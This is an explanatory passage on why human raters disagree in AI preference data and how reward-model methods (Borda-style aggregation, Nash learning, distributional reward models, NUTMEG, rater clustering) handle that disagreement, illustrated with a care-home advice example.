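| B: move into care | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| C: home as she is | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

B beats each of the other answers by 12 votes to 8, but A has the highest Borda count. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these shares puts A's score about 0.31 above B's. When raters compared only A and B, B was 0.41 ahead. The ranking flipped because the developer added an answer that no rater puts first, not because anyone changed their mind about A and B.

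The developer never chose the rule that makes A win, though the result might seem fair, since nobody ranks A last. Raters can also exploit the rule. If five of the 12 falsely said they preferred C to A, B would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have this incentive to misreport whenever a Borda count combines their votes.

The Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2 points, yet 80% of users would prefer an answer without the information. Siththaranjan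 and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has.

Other methods apply other rules. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for an answer, or a random mix of answers, that no alternative would beat in a head-to-head vote. In the care-home example it would choose B. Gölz and colleagues compared the methods by users' average satisfaction in the worst case. Nash learning had the best guarantee any method could have under their assumptions, while standard training could do far worse. This is a good argument for Nash learning if the aim is to satisfy users on average, but it doesn't help with the mother, whose interests count even though she isn't a user. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), every method of learning from preferences implicitly contains a rule for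 collective decisions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training reward models to predict a spread of possible scores for each answer. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. The answers' content explained 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, against 89% and 77% when they trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. The lower figure indicated that the model lacked some information that had affected the ratings.

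They then scored each answer by the bottom end of its spread, which penalises answers that divide people. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, one version of the model preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model, and it was almost as good at recognising helpful answers. But a developer can't tell from a wide spread what context is missing. In version one of the care-home example, answer A is better but divides the raters because some of them missed the medical error, so a developer who penalised divisive answers would mark it down.

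Detection is also still unreliable. Zhang and colleagues trained similar models on their two datasets. Given one pair with strong preferences on both sides and one other pair, the best models picked out the divisive pair 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 64.8% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Using group membership to find errors

A developer that knows something about the raters can try to separate mistakes from real differences. NUTMEG, a statistical model by Ivey and colleagues, assumes that each group of raters has its own true label for each item. A rater who is paying attention gives her group's label. Otherwise she answers according to her own habits, which match that label only by chance. The model estimates the labels and each rater's reliability together. It gives a low reliability score and less weight to raters who often disagree with their own group, but not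 to those who disagree with the majority along with the rest of their group.

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, for which they knew the true labels. The simulation had 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels per item. As the groups disagreed more often, older methods got more of the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for the closest older method. NUTMEG needs much more data for small groups. With five labels per item, it was right 92% of the time about a group that made up 30% of raters, but it would need more than 15 labels per item to do as well for a group that made up 10%.

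On real data the results were mixed. Ivey and colleagues grouped raters by gender, age, race or education. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than models trained on majority votes or on the raw labels, but for offensiveness the difference was not significant. When Ivey and colleagues read the offensiveness items, they found that people disagreed about matters such as whether swearing spoils an encouraging remark, and that these disagreements apparently did not follow the demographic groups.

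This is the method's main weakness. Suppose ten of the care-home raters are under 50 and ten are over 50, and each group votes 6 to 4 for B. NUTMEG would probably infer that B is the true label for both groups and treat the eight votes for A as errors, even if those raters were careful and had thought about the mother's wishes for years.

NUTMEG can also make the opposite mistake and treat an error as a difference in viewpoint. Suppose ten raters are nurses who recognise delirium and choose A, while the other ten aren't nurses, miss the delirium and choose B. The model would record A as the truth for nurses and B as the truth for everyone else, even though B is a medical error.

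Disagreement within groups is common in preference data. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two screened experts who judged each MultiPref pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. On pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other, the groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second excludes ties and comes from easier pairs. But a method that only looked for differences between experts and crowdworkers would clearly miss a lot of disagreement.

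A developer can instead group raters by how they vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) did this for 40 datasets in 18 languages, clustering raters who tended to agree. Models trained on the clusters classified text better than models trained on majority votes. This method could catch a disagreement that cuts across age and gender. However, it sets the number of clusters by how many raters each item has, which needn't match the number of viewpoints. The results were also scored against majority labels, so higher scores don't show that the clusters capture minority views. Nor does a cluster show whether its raters share a value or a blind spot, since either will make them vote alike.

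### Matching the response to the cause

Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule for developers whose data include repeated questions and an option to abstain. If many raters abstain, the developer should ask further questions or have the system abstain. If few abstain but lasting disagreement is high, the developer should personalise the system. If both are low, the developer should average out the noise.

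The rule does not account for lasting gaps in knowledge. In version one of the care-home example, raters who have never heard of delirium will choose B every time, so a developer following the rule would personalise. Some families would then get the false medical claim because they resemble the raters who believed it. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that lasting disagreement may have causes other than values, such as different readings of the task.

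Applying the rule to single questions would also take a lot of data. With the simulation's settings, the formula guarantees the right decision on one question with 95% probability only after about 36,000 ordinary votes and 9,000 repeated ones. The guarantee is very conservative, but even the simulation used 512 ordinary votes and up to 64 repeats per question, while MultiPref has only four votes per pair. A developer would have to pool similar questions, or run the tests on a sample and apply the result to the rest.

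With the results of such tests, a developer could respond as follows:

| Likely cause | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Haste or slips | Raters change their verdicts when asked again, and agree more with more time | More time, or more votes to average out the errors |
| Missing knowledge or skill | Help moves raters to the same answer, and they apply it to new cases | Better help or specialist raters, and new votes to replace the old ones |
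| Different readings of the question | Raters restate the question differently | A clearer question, then a new vote |
| Different tastes or values | Verdicts are stable and survive good help, and raters understand the question alike | A record of the spread of opinion, or answers adapted to the user |
| No settled verdict | Well-informed raters decline to choose, even after a small improvement to one answer | Several acceptable answers, with no reward for preferring one |

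If the samples from Zhang and colleagues are representative, false or garbled content contributes to the disagreement in over 500 of the roughly 4,000 split pairs in MultiPref and about 700 of the 2,900 in HelpSteer2. These are the pairs to send to specialists. Splits over length are more common but easier to handle, because a chatbot can ask users how much detail they want. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive pairs from training or handling them separately, but removing them all would also discard the pairs in which a minority had spotted an error.

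Personalisation is less suitable for the care-home question. If the daughter puts safety first, a chatbot that adapts to her will recommend the move, but the mother has to live with the result. In such cases it may be better to record the spread of opinion and have the chatbot explain what people on each side care about.

Accepting several answers is hard because a reward model gives each answer a single score. If the developer gives A and B equal scores because neither is better, then A+, the slightly improved copy of A, should score higher than A and will therefore also score higher than B. Single scores therefore can't represent the pattern in the small-improvement argument, where A+ is better than A but not better than B. Wang makes the same point about any system that maximises one number.

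The developer could score safety and respect for the mother's wishes separately, and reject an answer only if another is at least as good on both and better on one. *The Specification Trap* considers this a real improvement on a single score, but it rejects too few answers. Wang notes that it can't settle a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, since each is better in one respect. Someone still has to say which trade-offs are hard and which are obvious.

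### The system still has to answer

One objection is that a deployed system must act. The chatbot will give the daughter some reply whether or not philosophers think there is a right one. As *The Specification Trap* says, a system with several principles must still decide which takes priority in each case, and the principles don't settle that. If the developer has to pick an answer anyway, finding out why the raters disagreed may seem pointless.

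The objection is right that a developer can't avoid choosing. Presenting both options is also a choice, and the daughter may find it unhelpful if she has already spent weeks going back and forth. Some other systems can't present options at all. Wang's example is a self-driving car, which has to select a path at every moment. Engineers assign weights to safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and adjust those weights in test scenarios. According to Wang, no one claims that the weights are a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk.

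But the cause of the disagreement often changes what the system should do. In version one, the chatbot should tell the daughter to get her mother to a doctor quickly, and no rule for combining the raters' votes would reliably produce that advice. In version two, the developer needs a rule for handling the disagreement, such as presenting both answers or following the majority. Standard training uses a Borda count by default. A developer that wants a different rule has to choose one and should say openly which it chose.

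Wang's other example, the allocation of donated livers, shows how this might work. Sharing livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients more equal access but increases transport time and the risk of damage to the organ. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies and ruled out those that were worse than another policy in some respect and better in none. They left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers have chosen, a computer can immediately rank the patients for each liver.

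Wang would say that a system following such a policy has picked an option without resolving the hard choice. That hardly matters when choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but it does matter in the mother's case, so the chatbot should present its advice as one reasonable view. The developer should correct the answer if it later finds that the raters missed a medical fact.
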